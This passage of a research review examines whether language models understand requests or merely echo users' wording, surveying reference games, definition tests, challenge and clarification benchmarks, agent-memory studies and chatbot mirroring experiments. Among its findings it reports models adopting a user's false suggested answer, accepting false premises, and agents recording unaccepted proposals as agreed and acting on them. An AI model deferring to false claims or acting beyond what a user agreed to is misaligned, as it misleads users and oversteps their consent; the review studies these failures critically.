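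The basket game nevertheless shows that a pair can keep reusing the same words while becoming less accurate. In the model pairs, at least 60% of the content words in each description had appeared in the previous round's description of the same basket, and this share held steady while accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. Because the roles never changed, most of this overlap was probably the director repeating itself, so it measures consistency more than mirroring.

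The model matchers mirrored the director's wording, often repeating the whole description as they placed a basket, whereas a human matcher would type "done" or "got it". Sometimes a model matcher asked a question, got a suitable answer and still placed the wrong basket.

Mixed pairs did badly whichever role the model had. When a person directed, accuracy was the lowest of the four combinations in the first round and did not improve. When GPT-5.2 directed, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, while the model introduced more and more new words for the same baskets. Jones and colleagues also found that mixed pairs, the case that matters most to users, did worse than pairs of people.

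Pairs of older models did not match people either. Zhao and Conwell (*Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, 2025) compared recorded human games with games between five other models. The people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but according to Bingham, the model pairs formed no comparable conventions.

Even a high score can be misleading if partners can copy each other's answers. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game for pairs of models in which each player has three photographs and must work out which ones the partner also has. Copies of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But the models often announced their answers during the conversation, so a partner could copy them.

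Copying a partner's answers helps only when both players happen to have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined. In those rounds, GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.10 points higher (out of 6) than in the other rounds, while the difference for people was less than 0.1. A revised prompt that told the models not to reveal their guesses, among other changes, reduced GPT-4.1's difference to 0.26. Some of GPT-4.1's apparent success in the original games therefore came from mirroring its partner's answers.

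### Rewarding success and brevity

People get tired of typing a 58-word description, but a model has no comparable reason to shorten one. Prompting only partly makes up for this. When Hua and Artzi told GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to make their messages shorter and shorter, the models did so but kept changing the words, so no stable name emerged. The models behaved more like people only when they were also told to reuse words from their earlier messages. Hua, Wang and Artzi had similar trouble in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), even with prompts that explained the behaviour and gave examples.

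Two smaller models in the 2024 study had the opposite problem and repeated their first message about each photograph for the whole game. Hua and Artzi then gave these models the 54 human transcripts and altered versions in which the speaker never changed the original description. Both models assigned a higher probability to the altered version every time. Although their wording was consistent, nothing suggests that they had adapted to a partner.

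In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. Two models played games with four pictures. At each step, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions, and a listener model guessed the target from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that was longer or had failed.

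The trained speaker then played new games with people. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end of a game, people responded faster to this speaker than to models without the training.

The speaker learned to keep words it had already used and drop the rest, although nothing in the training compared a description with earlier ones for the same picture. In one game, it stopped mentioning a figure's "triangle tail" after the first few turns, and the listener still chose correctly. Presumably a short description was more likely to succeed if it used words the listener had already connected with the picture.

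Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers on each goal alone. The speaker rewarded only for success reused whole messages, which grew about 7% longer over a game. The speaker rewarded only for brevity wrote short messages, but a simulated listener's accuracy with them was close to chance. Rewarding success produced the repetition, but speakers needed both rewards to develop a useful shorthand.

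The success-only speaker behaved rather like GPT-5 in the tangram games, giving long, consistent and mostly effective descriptions. This fits the idea that ordinary training gives models little reason to shorten their descriptions, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5's training differed in many other ways. Some human speakers in the same experiment also kept using long, changing descriptions, so a failure to shorten them does not by itself distinguish a model from a person.

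These games tested adaptation in only one direction, because the model always spoke and the person could only click on a picture. The training rewarded the model only for getting its own meaning across, but a user who says "stale branches" needs the model to work out what the phrase means.

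## Tests of task understanding that wording alone cannot pass

Most requests to an assistant can't be checked as clearly as the matcher's choice in a reference game, so researchers have designed tests that a model would probably fail if it only reused its user's words. In some tests, they change the wording or insert a mistake. In others, they examine what the model does next, sometimes much later.

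### How much an echo proves

An echo is evidence of comprehension only if a model is likelier to echo a request when it has understood it than when it hasn't. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that an assistant will interpret a request correctly. Suppose also that the assistant repeats the user's phrase 90% of the time when it has understood and 80% of the time when it hasn't. (All these numbers are invented.) After an echo, the probability that it understood is

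(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 72%

The echo raises the probability that the assistant has understood by only two percentage points. Suppose the assistant instead correctly restates what the user meant in different words. If it does this 60% of the time when it has understood and 10% of the time when it hasn't, the probability rises to 0.42 / 0.45, or about 93%.

The ratio between the two rates determines how strong the evidence is. It is 1.125 for the echo and 6 for the restatement. The ratio can also fall below 1, because a model that is unsure what "stale" means might stick more closely to the user's wording. If it echoed 80% of the time when it understood and 90% of the time when it didn't, an echo would lower the probability that it had understood from 70% to about 67%.

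Further repetitions of the phrase add little evidence of understanding because they are not independent. An assistant that has misread "stale branches" can keep using the phrase without correcting its mistake. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability of understanding from 70% to 88%, but ten repetitions would raise it by much less.

To find the real rates, researchers would have to record whether each reply echoed the request and whether the model then acted correctly. The tests below check for behaviour with a higher ratio, which a model would rarely produce without understanding the request.

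### Changing the word or its meaning

The assistant should delete the same branches if a programmer replaces "stale" with a synonym, or with an invented word and a definition, but different branches if the programmer keeps "stale" and changes its definition. A model that relies on familiar wording will tend to get at least one of these cases wrong.

The best current models follow a stated definition almost perfectly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Terra on 95%. Without the redefinition, both used the word's usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition changed their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63% of the questions.

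Models did much worse when a term had a definition they couldn't see. Wu and Xiao made up specialist vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked models multiple-choice questions that depended on what the terms meant. The table gives the error rates for models that weren't shown the definitions.

| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
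| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

With a short explanation based on the real definition, GPT-6 Astra's overall error rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek's from 28.5% to 2.9%. Redefined words caused more errors than invented ones, presumably because an invented word has no usual meaning that the models could use instead. A team therefore risks more errors by redefining a word like "stale" than by inventing a new one.

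Asking the model again doesn't reliably expose such an error. In a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong at first, and for 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On redefined words, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its accuracy rose only from 70% to 71% with its own explanation of the term, compared with 97% with the source's definition. A model's paraphrase can therefore be fluent but wrong, and it is good evidence only after the user has checked it.

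Not all these errors are failures of comprehension. One of Wu and Xiao's contracts requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of "the Trademarks", which a definition elsewhere limits to names listed in an exhibit. A person who saw only the reporting clause would probably also assume that it covered similar names. The models could not ask for the definition because the test was multiple-choice.

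Another weakness is that a model drafted the answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 questions, most chosen because two other models had disagreed with the key or with each other, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported. In real contracts, adding the definitions fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but introduced 83 new ones. Some of the new errors may reflect bad questions rather than misreadings.

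Models have also failed to follow definitions they were given. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) redefined logical operators and circuit components in 30 short problems and found that three leading models kept reverting to the standard meanings. The problems were designed to trigger this failure, so they show that it can happen but not how common it is.

A definition can also lose its effect as the conversation goes on. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then gave it unfinished sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. But adding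 one sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" after the instruction made "mouse" the likelier ending again.

The extra sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition, so simple copying of "mouse" doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal may even be reasonable, because if someone announces that "letter" now means mouse and then calls a mouse a mouse, a listener has some reason to doubt the announcement. A fair test should use the new meaning consistently, or state which source takes priority when sources conflict.

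### Planting a false assumption

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to delete "the branches we merged on Friday", but nobody merged anything on Friday. The assistant shows that it has compared the request with the merge history if it replies that the last merge was on Wednesday, rather than repeating the phrase and starting to delete branches.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, ran a test like this on the positions of German political parties. In one question, they asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls within the EU. The party does favour them, but Llama-3-8B replied that many voters seemed angry because the AfD was not in favour, which repeats the false claim in almost the same words.

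GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%, while the rest were unclear. A small Mistral model accepted it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%. To check whether missing knowledge of the parties' positions explained these results, the researchers also asked the models directly, for example, "Is it true that the AfD is in favour of permanent border controls?" They asked about a true and a false version of each claim, three times each.

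GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly. Even where it got all six versions right, it rejected the false assumption in all three attempts on only 53% of the loaded questions. Missing knowledge therefore explains at most part of its failure on the loaded questions.

But a model may go along with a mistake it has noticed, so the test measures willingness to contradict the user as well as comprehension. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of direct questions when the correct answer was yes and on 63.6% when it was no, so it may have been reluctant to disagree.

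A model could also pass by objecting to everything, because the researchers did not analyse answers to questions whose assumptions were true. This is a concern because GPT-4o sometimes rejected claims about the AfD consistently even when its direct answers suggested that it knew little about the party's position. Mixing true and false assumptions would show whether a model can tell them apart.

Testing an assistant with a wrong term takes more care than testing it with a false claim, because the assistant can repeat the term and still understand the task. If a user calls their whole computer "the hard drive", the assistant can reasonably do the same while fixing the computer. Correcting the user would matter more if they were about to order a new hard drive.

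### Challenging the model's answer

An assistant may acknowledge a correction without acting on it, so a test of updating should ignore the acknowledgement and check what changed.

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested five models on maths problems. They asked the models to mark their final answers so that an automatic check could ignore any apology around them. They then challenged each answer in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never correct.

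The table shows the results for 2,511 solvable problems. Where there is a range, it covers the three kinds of challenge.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | At most 62% |

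Both columns are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. GPT-4o kept nearly all its right answers but also most of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but dropped between 31% and 43% of its right answers, so someone who tested it only on mistakes would think it took corrections well. Claude's correction rate is less certain than the others because it got only about 50 of these problems wrong.

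Some models adopted an answer the user suggested. Across 2,600 problems that had no solution, Claude gave the answer "36" 1,127 times after the user suggested it. The suggestion barely affected GPT-4o.

On the unsolvable problems, a model's explanation could also look like comprehension without affecting its final answer. One problem put −6 crayons in each row. The right response was to point out that the problem had no answer, but all five models gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Claude mentioned the difficulty in about 70% of its wrong answers, then gave a final answer as though the problem were solvable. The 70% figure comes from an automatic classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

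However, none of the three challenges was a real correction. "Are you sure?" contains no new information, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" contains only a false suggestion. By contrast, "By stale, I meant merged" gives the assistant information it could not have worked out alone. A closer test of updating would mix true and false corrections, give a reason for each, and check whether the change lasted into later turns. The results may also differ for tasks other than maths and for newer models.

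### Counting clarifying questions

An assistant that asks whether "stale" means merged or untouched since spring shows that it noticed both readings. Researchers tally such questions along with other grounding acts, the moves that conversation partners use to establish shared understanding.

An early attempt, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), compared how often models and expert human listeners, such as teachers, produced clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. Models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce them, according to the summary by Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß.

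A total of this kind can be misleading because echoes may count towards it, so a model could raise its total by mirroring its users more. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, classify a reply such as "I can help you write a story" as an acknowledgement because it repeats part of the request. They found that models produced too many acknowledgements and warn that these give a false sense of understanding.

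Shaikh and colleagues used a language model to label turns from WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat and MultiWOZ, a set of booking conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for their users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so the AI assistants' low rate may not mean that they clarify too little.

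Users' corrections are more revealing. In the chats with AI models, 18% of users' turns corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, though people ask chatbots for a much wider range of things than hotel and train bookings. Problems also tended to continue. In WildChat, users had a 12% chance of correcting the model or rephrasing a request at first, but a 30% chance if they had done so in their previous turn.

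Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat to compare models on the same requests. A model should ask a clarifying question about some requests, ask a follow-up question about others and answer the rest. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the expected kind of question only 2% of the time when one was needed. If the four categories of request are about equally common, a model that never asked anything would score about 25%.

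These models hardly ever asked for clarification, but it is less clear how often they should have. The benchmark's labels come from a forecasting model that predicted, from the opening message alone, what the user would do after the reply. This forecaster scored only 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the researchers selected messages on which its prediction was both confident and correct. One message labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", though a list of common causes would be a sensible answer.

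A clarifying question can also show almost as little understanding as repeating the user's words. "Could you tell me more about what you need?" fits almost any request, so asking it is little evidence that the model noticed what was ambiguous in this one. Tests that count clarifying questions should give more credit to those that name the competing interpretations, regardless of how users feel about being asked.

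### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also draw impressive wording from its training rather than from the user. It may define "stale branch" correctly and still pick the wrong branches. A good definition may therefore not show that a model understands a term, although teachers usually accept one as evidence that a student does.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus for the same reason. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual human misunderstandings. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone.

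More formally, let *f*(x) be 1 if someone counts x as a valid example or definition of the concept and 0 if not, and let *f*\* be the correct judgement. A set of questions S is a keystone if any person whose *f* matches *f*\* on all of S also matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on all of S but not everywhere. This can happen if models misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't.

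To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the failure rate was .55 for classifying examples and .40 for both writing new examples under set conditions and editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

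The models got about 27% of the examples wrong. The .55 is double the error rate. Because a model could guess half the classifications correctly, the researchers doubled the rate so that a score of 1 would match random guessing. The other two rates are ordinary percentages.

Mancoridis and colleagues also have no measured human score for comparison. Instead, they give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for the psychology questions, in which models judged whether online forum posts showed particular biases. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a post is an example of it.

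In a second experiment, models produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. On an inconsistency scale from 0 (completely consistent) to 1 (guessing), GPT-4o scored .64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored .03. Scores varied greatly between models even then, and they shouldn't be applied to current models.

More recent work suggests that the gap persists. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models know a great deal about software terms and can tell when someone uses one in the wrong context. But they often fail to notice that a definition is incomplete, and they reject some correct definitions. This is a second way fluent knowledge of a term can fail to carry over to another task, since judging a definition is different from writing one.

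### Remembering what the user agreed to

An acknowledgement such as "got it" is useful only if the information affects what the assistant does later. Testing this requires a later question or task that the assistant can't handle by finding the same words again.

For *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about recorded conversations in which two people explored rooms or compared pictures. A conversation might mention several sofas, so searching for "sofa" would not be enough to answer a question about the colour of the one in the TV room. Other questions required distinguishing "the second house that I visited" from the second house that "you" visited.

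No model scored above 58% on any type of question, even with the whole conversation available, while people got 87.5% right. The models were small and open, and they read other people's conversations rather than taking part in them. Remembering the words was not enough if the model lost track of which things went together. When Llama 3.1 8B received only the passages a search had picked out as relevant, its accuracy on questions about location in the room-exploring conversations fell from 46% to between 8% and 20%.

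Assistants that act for their users also need to remember who agreed to what. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in personal agents, which keep memories between sessions and can do things such as send messages. In one scenario, the agent offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

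The proposal and the later task are the same in both versions, so an agent cannot choose the right action in both by repeating the arrangement it remembers. An agent scored a point only if it handled both versions correctly. Across four models with several memory systems, the highest score was .23, slightly below the .25 an agent would average by tossing a coin each time to decide whether to act or ask. Agents that nearly always act, or nearly always ask, will score close to zero, so a low score may partly reflect a strong habit rather than a complete inability to tell the cases apart.

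Forgetting explained only some of the errors. With the full conversation history available, scores were still between .03 and .14, and 71% of the errors occurred even though the necessary evidence was accessible. Telling the agents explicitly whether the user had accepted each proposal raised the score from .09 to .34 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from .07 to .41 for DeepSeek-Flash. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek with its reasoning mode on reached .73 when it had this information.

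Memory sometimes made the problem worse. The researchers examined how two complete agent systems, Hermes and OpenJarvis, recorded proposals the user had never accepted. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. An agent could later repeat such a proposal accurately but treat it as something the user had agreed to.

The histories were synthetic, and the four models were smaller or cheaper ones rather than the strongest available. Real conversations are also less clear-cut. The researchers found that WildChat users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and did not take up 24.3%. The agents treated the two similarly, but a person reading the transcript might also sometimes struggle to tell them apart.

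### What success on long tasks adds

Many of these tests used older or smaller models, and most were designed to find failures. The strongest current models complete long tasks that they could not complete by repetition. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. To update a customer's record correctly, for instance, a model has to find the right record and change the right fields, which it can't do from the wording of the request alone.

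In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and models had to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% under the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But a model can fall short of that standard without having misread the request.

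These scores would be hard to explain if the models only reused their users' words. On the functional definition of comprehension, the scores are good evidence that current models often work out what a request means and act on it.

That evidence affects how much a user should trust the model before it replies, but it does not make an echo more informative. If a model interprets 95% of requests correctly, an echo raises the probability that it interpreted a particular request correctly to only about 95.5%, using the invented echo rates from earlier. A correct restatement would raise it to about 99%.

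The 95% may also be too high for an ambiguous request. In Wu and Xiao's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed almost every definition it received, but it got more than a third of the questions about redefined words wrong when the definition was missing. "Stale branches" is closer to the case with a missing definition if the programmer's team has its own meaning for "stale" and the assistant hasn't seen it.

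## Experiments on whether mirroring makes users feel understood

Repeating a user's words may be weak evidence that a model has understood a request, but it might still make the user feel understood. To test this, researchers have built chatbots that reuse their users' language to different degrees and asked people to rate them.

Few of these researchers asked about perceived understanding, a user's judgement of how well the model understood them. Most asked about liking, trust, satisfaction or effort, which can differ from perceived understanding. A customer might feel that a chatbot understood their complaint and still be dissatisfied because it refused a refund.

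### Reusing the user's words

A person who asks about "lectures" and gets an answer about "courses" has to work out whether they are the same thing. Linnemann and Jucks (2018), in *Can I Trust the Spoken Dialogue System*, found signs of this extra work. They had 130 people read questions aloud to a voice system that either reused their words in its answers or did not. People found the exchange more mentally demanding when the system did not reuse their words. In a second experiment, 135 people listened online to a conversation between someone else and the same system. They judged the system to be more likeable and to have more integrity when it reused the speaker's words.

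Linnemann and Jucks studied usability and trust rather than perceived understanding. The people who found the matching system likeable were only listening to the conversation, so the system was repeating somebody else's words. These listeners may simply have liked how smoothly the conversation went.

Spillner and Wenig (2021), in *Talk to Me on My Level*, tested a text chatbot called Konrad, which answered questions about films at an invented cinema. They compared three versions, with 25 people using each to find a film they would like to see:

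- **Baseline:** Konrad replied with fixed templates.
- **Word substitution:** Konrad put the user's own terms into the templates, so someone who asked about a film's "story" read about its "story" and not its "plot".
- **Sentence transformation:** Konrad built its answer out of the user's question, turning "Does the movie run on Wednesday?" into "Yes, the movie runs on Wednesday". It also copied some of the user's punctuation and emoji.

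All three versions gave the same information. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline in people's ratings.

| Measure | Baseline | Word substitution | Sentence transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konrad's words that came from the user's last message | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| Overall workload (0–100) | 45.6 | 37.0 | 34.4* |
| Effort (0–100) | 55.8 | 39.2* | 41.6 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 54.6 | 36.2* | 38.2 |
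| Engagement (1–5) | 2.71 | 3.04* | 2.94 |

The four marked differences have a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) between 0.69 and 0.86, which is fairly large. But with 25 people in each group, a *d* of 0.69 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small.

Matching seems to have made Konrad less tiring to use without changing what people thought of it. Users rated all three versions similarly for qualities such as friendliness and politeness, and for knowledge of films. None of the measures Spillner and Wenig describe covers whether Konrad understood the user. They suggest that people may have found the matching versions more engaging because the replies were more varied or informal. Seeing their own terms repeated may also have helped users spot errors, since Konrad failed to answer about 23% of queries correctly.

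In a University of Twente thesis, *Lexical Alignment in Collaborative Interactions with a Conversational Agent*, people played a map game with a chatbot. Players did better with a chatbot that matched their words than with one that deliberately used different words, and they thought the matching chatbot contributed more to a fluent interaction. Their workload did not differ significantly. Because the thesis compares matching with deliberate mismatching, the differences may reflect harm from mismatching rather than any benefit from matching.

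The largest test involved a much cruder kind of mirroring. *Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that Amazon Alexa users could talk to during a 2018 competition. For half the users, the chatbot sometimes began its reply by repeating their message with the pronouns swapped, so that "I love my dog" would become "You love your dog". It did this only with messages of two to nine words that contained "I" or "you", and only half the time. Pichl and colleagues call this paraphrasing, but it is nearly verbatim repetition.

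The average rating was 3.49 over 3,730 conversations without the echoes and 3.53 over 3,681 conversations with them. Pichl and colleagues conclude that the echoes raised ratings, but they report neither a significance test nor the standard deviation needed to run one. It is still possible to work out how small the standard deviation, *s*, would have to be. The standard error of the difference is

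*s* × √(1/3,730 + 1/3,681) ≈ 0.023*s*

The difference of 0.04 was probably not significant. To be significant at the 5% level, it would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which requires the standard deviation *s* to be below about 0.88. Ratings from one to five with an average near 3.5 usually vary more than that. If *s* were 1.3, for example, the *p* value would be about .19. Even if the difference was 0.05 before rounding, *s* would have to be below 1.1.

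The effect was also tiny. For comparison, the same team raised the average rating by 0.05 by having the chatbot offer a single piece of trivia instead of three in a row. The echoes appeared in only some replies, so more frequent echoing might have had a larger effect, positive or negative. The single overall rating can't show whether anyone felt more understood.

### Verbatim echo, paraphrase and acknowledgement

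A chatbot can repeat, rephrase or just acknowledge what a user has said. In grounding theory, these are different kinds of evidence of understanding, so users may react differently to each.

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, compared three ways a chatbot can refer to an earlier conversation. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people told a chatbot about their flossing habits. For one group, the chatbot mentioned the previous week's conversation only in general terms. For another, it quoted what they had said, as in "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'", and for the third, it paraphrased them, as in "Last week you said that your teeth hurt".

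In the final week, people rated both the quoting and the paraphrasing chatbots as more engaged and more intelligent than the one that did neither (*p* values from .002 to .044). Ratings for quoting and paraphrasing did not differ significantly. Paraphrasing scored slightly higher for engagement, but with about 55 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. None of the three chatbots made people significantly more eager to keep using it.

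The measure closest to perceived understanding was how much people agreed that the chatbot "was NOT paying attention to what I said". They disagreed more when the chatbot quoted or paraphrased them. But attention is only the first step in Clark and Schaefer's account, and a listener can pay close attention and still misunderstand.

The benefit may also have come more from memory than from wording, since quoting and paraphrasing both showed that the chatbot had kept last week's answer, which an echo in the next reply would not show. Software produced the paraphrases by sorting each answer into a category and retrieving a sentence that the researchers had written for that category. The quoting chatbot only had to store the text, yet its ratings were not significantly lower than the paraphrasing chatbot's.

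Cox and colleagues then interviewed 15 participants, five from each group, and described all three formats to them. All 15 gave the lowest rank to the chatbot that neither quoted nor paraphrased. Ten preferred paraphrase and five preferred quotation, a split that could easily arise by chance if people had no general preference (*p* = .30).

One person disliked the quotations because the chatbot was obviously "copying and pasting". Another said the paraphrases felt like a friend remembering an earlier chat. But some people didn't trust a chatbot to restate their words accurately, and one liked seeing the exact wording of the plan they had agreed to try. People who preferred quotation tended to think of the chatbot as a tool, and those who preferred paraphrase saw it as a conversation partner.

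Being quoted by a chatbot can seem intrusive to some people, even if others find it attentive. People whose chatbot quoted them were more concerned than the group without references that it was collecting too much personal information (*p* = .023), although concern was low in every group. One participant called it "unnerving" that the chatbot had remembered their words.

The best evidence on acknowledgements comes from *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which a voice chatbot based on GPT-4o interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. A human researcher then asked the students what the interview had been like.

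Of the chatbot's 428 turns, 27.1% contained only an acknowledgement and 7.0% restated what the student had said. Students who praised the chatbot's listening pointed to the restatements. One said the chatbot would "repeat it in different ways to make it feel like" it was listening, and thought that was "cool". This student apparently recognised paraphrase as a technique and liked it anyway. Others noticed the chatbot's frequent stock phrases, such as "wow, that's interesting", and found them hollow.

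This fits the grounding account, because "wow, that's interesting" would have suited almost any answer. But the study was not an experiment, and Zhang and colleagues call the link only suggestive. Acknowledgements were also nearly four times as common as restatements, so students had more chances to tire of them. Students might have been just as irritated by a chatbot that began every reply with "so what you're saying is".

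### A chatbot that adapted its style and satisfied people less

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) predicted that users would prefer a chatbot that adapted to their style, because language style matching correlates with rapport between people. They preregistered this prediction, but their results showed the opposite.

In their experiment, 162 American adults each spent ten minutes talking to a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The fixed version had instructions to be friendly and moderately formal throughout. Before each reply in the adaptive version, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and gave the model a matching instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone. Brandt and Wang did not tell participants which version they had.

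People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot than with the fixed version (*d* = 0.35, *p* = .009). They also found it less personal (*p* = .046) and less human-like (*p* = .022). Trust, rapport, engagement and the sense of being with someone did not differ significantly. People rated how much the chatbot seemed to adapt to the way they talked at 3.74 out of 5 for the adaptive version and 4.14 for the fixed one (*d* = 0.48, *p* = .003).

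This is strong evidence against assuming that a chatbot will please people more if it adapts to their style. The evidence that adaptation does harm is weaker, because Brandt and Wang tested seven main outcomes and none of the differences between the two styles would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Even with that correction, the results would not support the original prediction.

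It is less clear that mirroring was to blame. Matching of users' function words declined during conversations with the fixed version and stayed steadier with the adaptive one, but the two versions matched about equally well on average. The experiment therefore mainly compared a constant style with one that the software could change at every turn.

Brandt and Wang suggest that these changes made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept stepping out of character. Their survey asked whether the chatbot had used a consistent style, which could have tested this, but they report no result for that question. There are simpler explanations. The added instructions may have made a small model's replies worse, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have given higher ratings on every question, including the one about adaptation.

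Perceived understanding was only a small part of the study. One of the four statements about personalisation was "The chatbot seemed to understand my preferences", but Brandt and Wang do not report the responses to it separately.

### Mirroring a user's personality

The most direct question about feeling understood comes from experiments in which chatbots mirrored users' personalities. In the last of three experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 100 people completed a questionnaire covering five personality traits. Each person then talked to two versions of GPT-4.1, one instructed to express that person's own profile and the other to express its opposite. A sociable, agreeable person would therefore talk to one chatbot with those traits and one that was withdrawn and disagreeable.

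After the conversations, people rated each chatbot on six statements, including "I felt that they understood me". Castiello and colleagues averaged the six ratings into an affiliation score. People felt closer to the chatbot that shared their personality (*d* = 0.57, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.78), and 64% gave it the higher score. Castiello and colleagues list feeling understood among the reactions that favoured that chatbot.

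That rating is hard to separate from liking, because answers to the six statements were so closely related that they behaved like a single measure. The mirroring chatbot was also more pleasant, sending more positive messages than its opposite (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74). The people who most preferred it scored high on agreeableness or extraversion, and reversing those traits would make a chatbot hostile or withdrawn. Some of the 64% may therefore have simply preferred the friendlier chatbot.

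Pleasantness can't explain everything, though. In the first experiment, 89 people talked to an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. Most preferred the calm version, but the more anxious people were, the closer they tended to feel to the anxious one (a rank correlation of .30). Feeling similar to it and understood by it seemed to contribute. In the second experiment, with 97 people, there was a comparable correlation of .28 between people's extroversion and their affiliation with an extroverted chatbot, but only feelings of similarity stood out as a contributor.

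A control modeled on pseudo-dyads would help separate the two explanations. Each participant could talk to one chatbot with their own profile and another with the profile of an equally agreeable participant. If people still felt better understood by the chatbot with their own profile, pleasantness would be a poor explanation.

Sharing someone's personality is different from repeating their words. In the first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues limited how much of the conversation the model could see, partly to stop its language drifting towards the participant's. Their results therefore provide little evidence about lexical mirroring.

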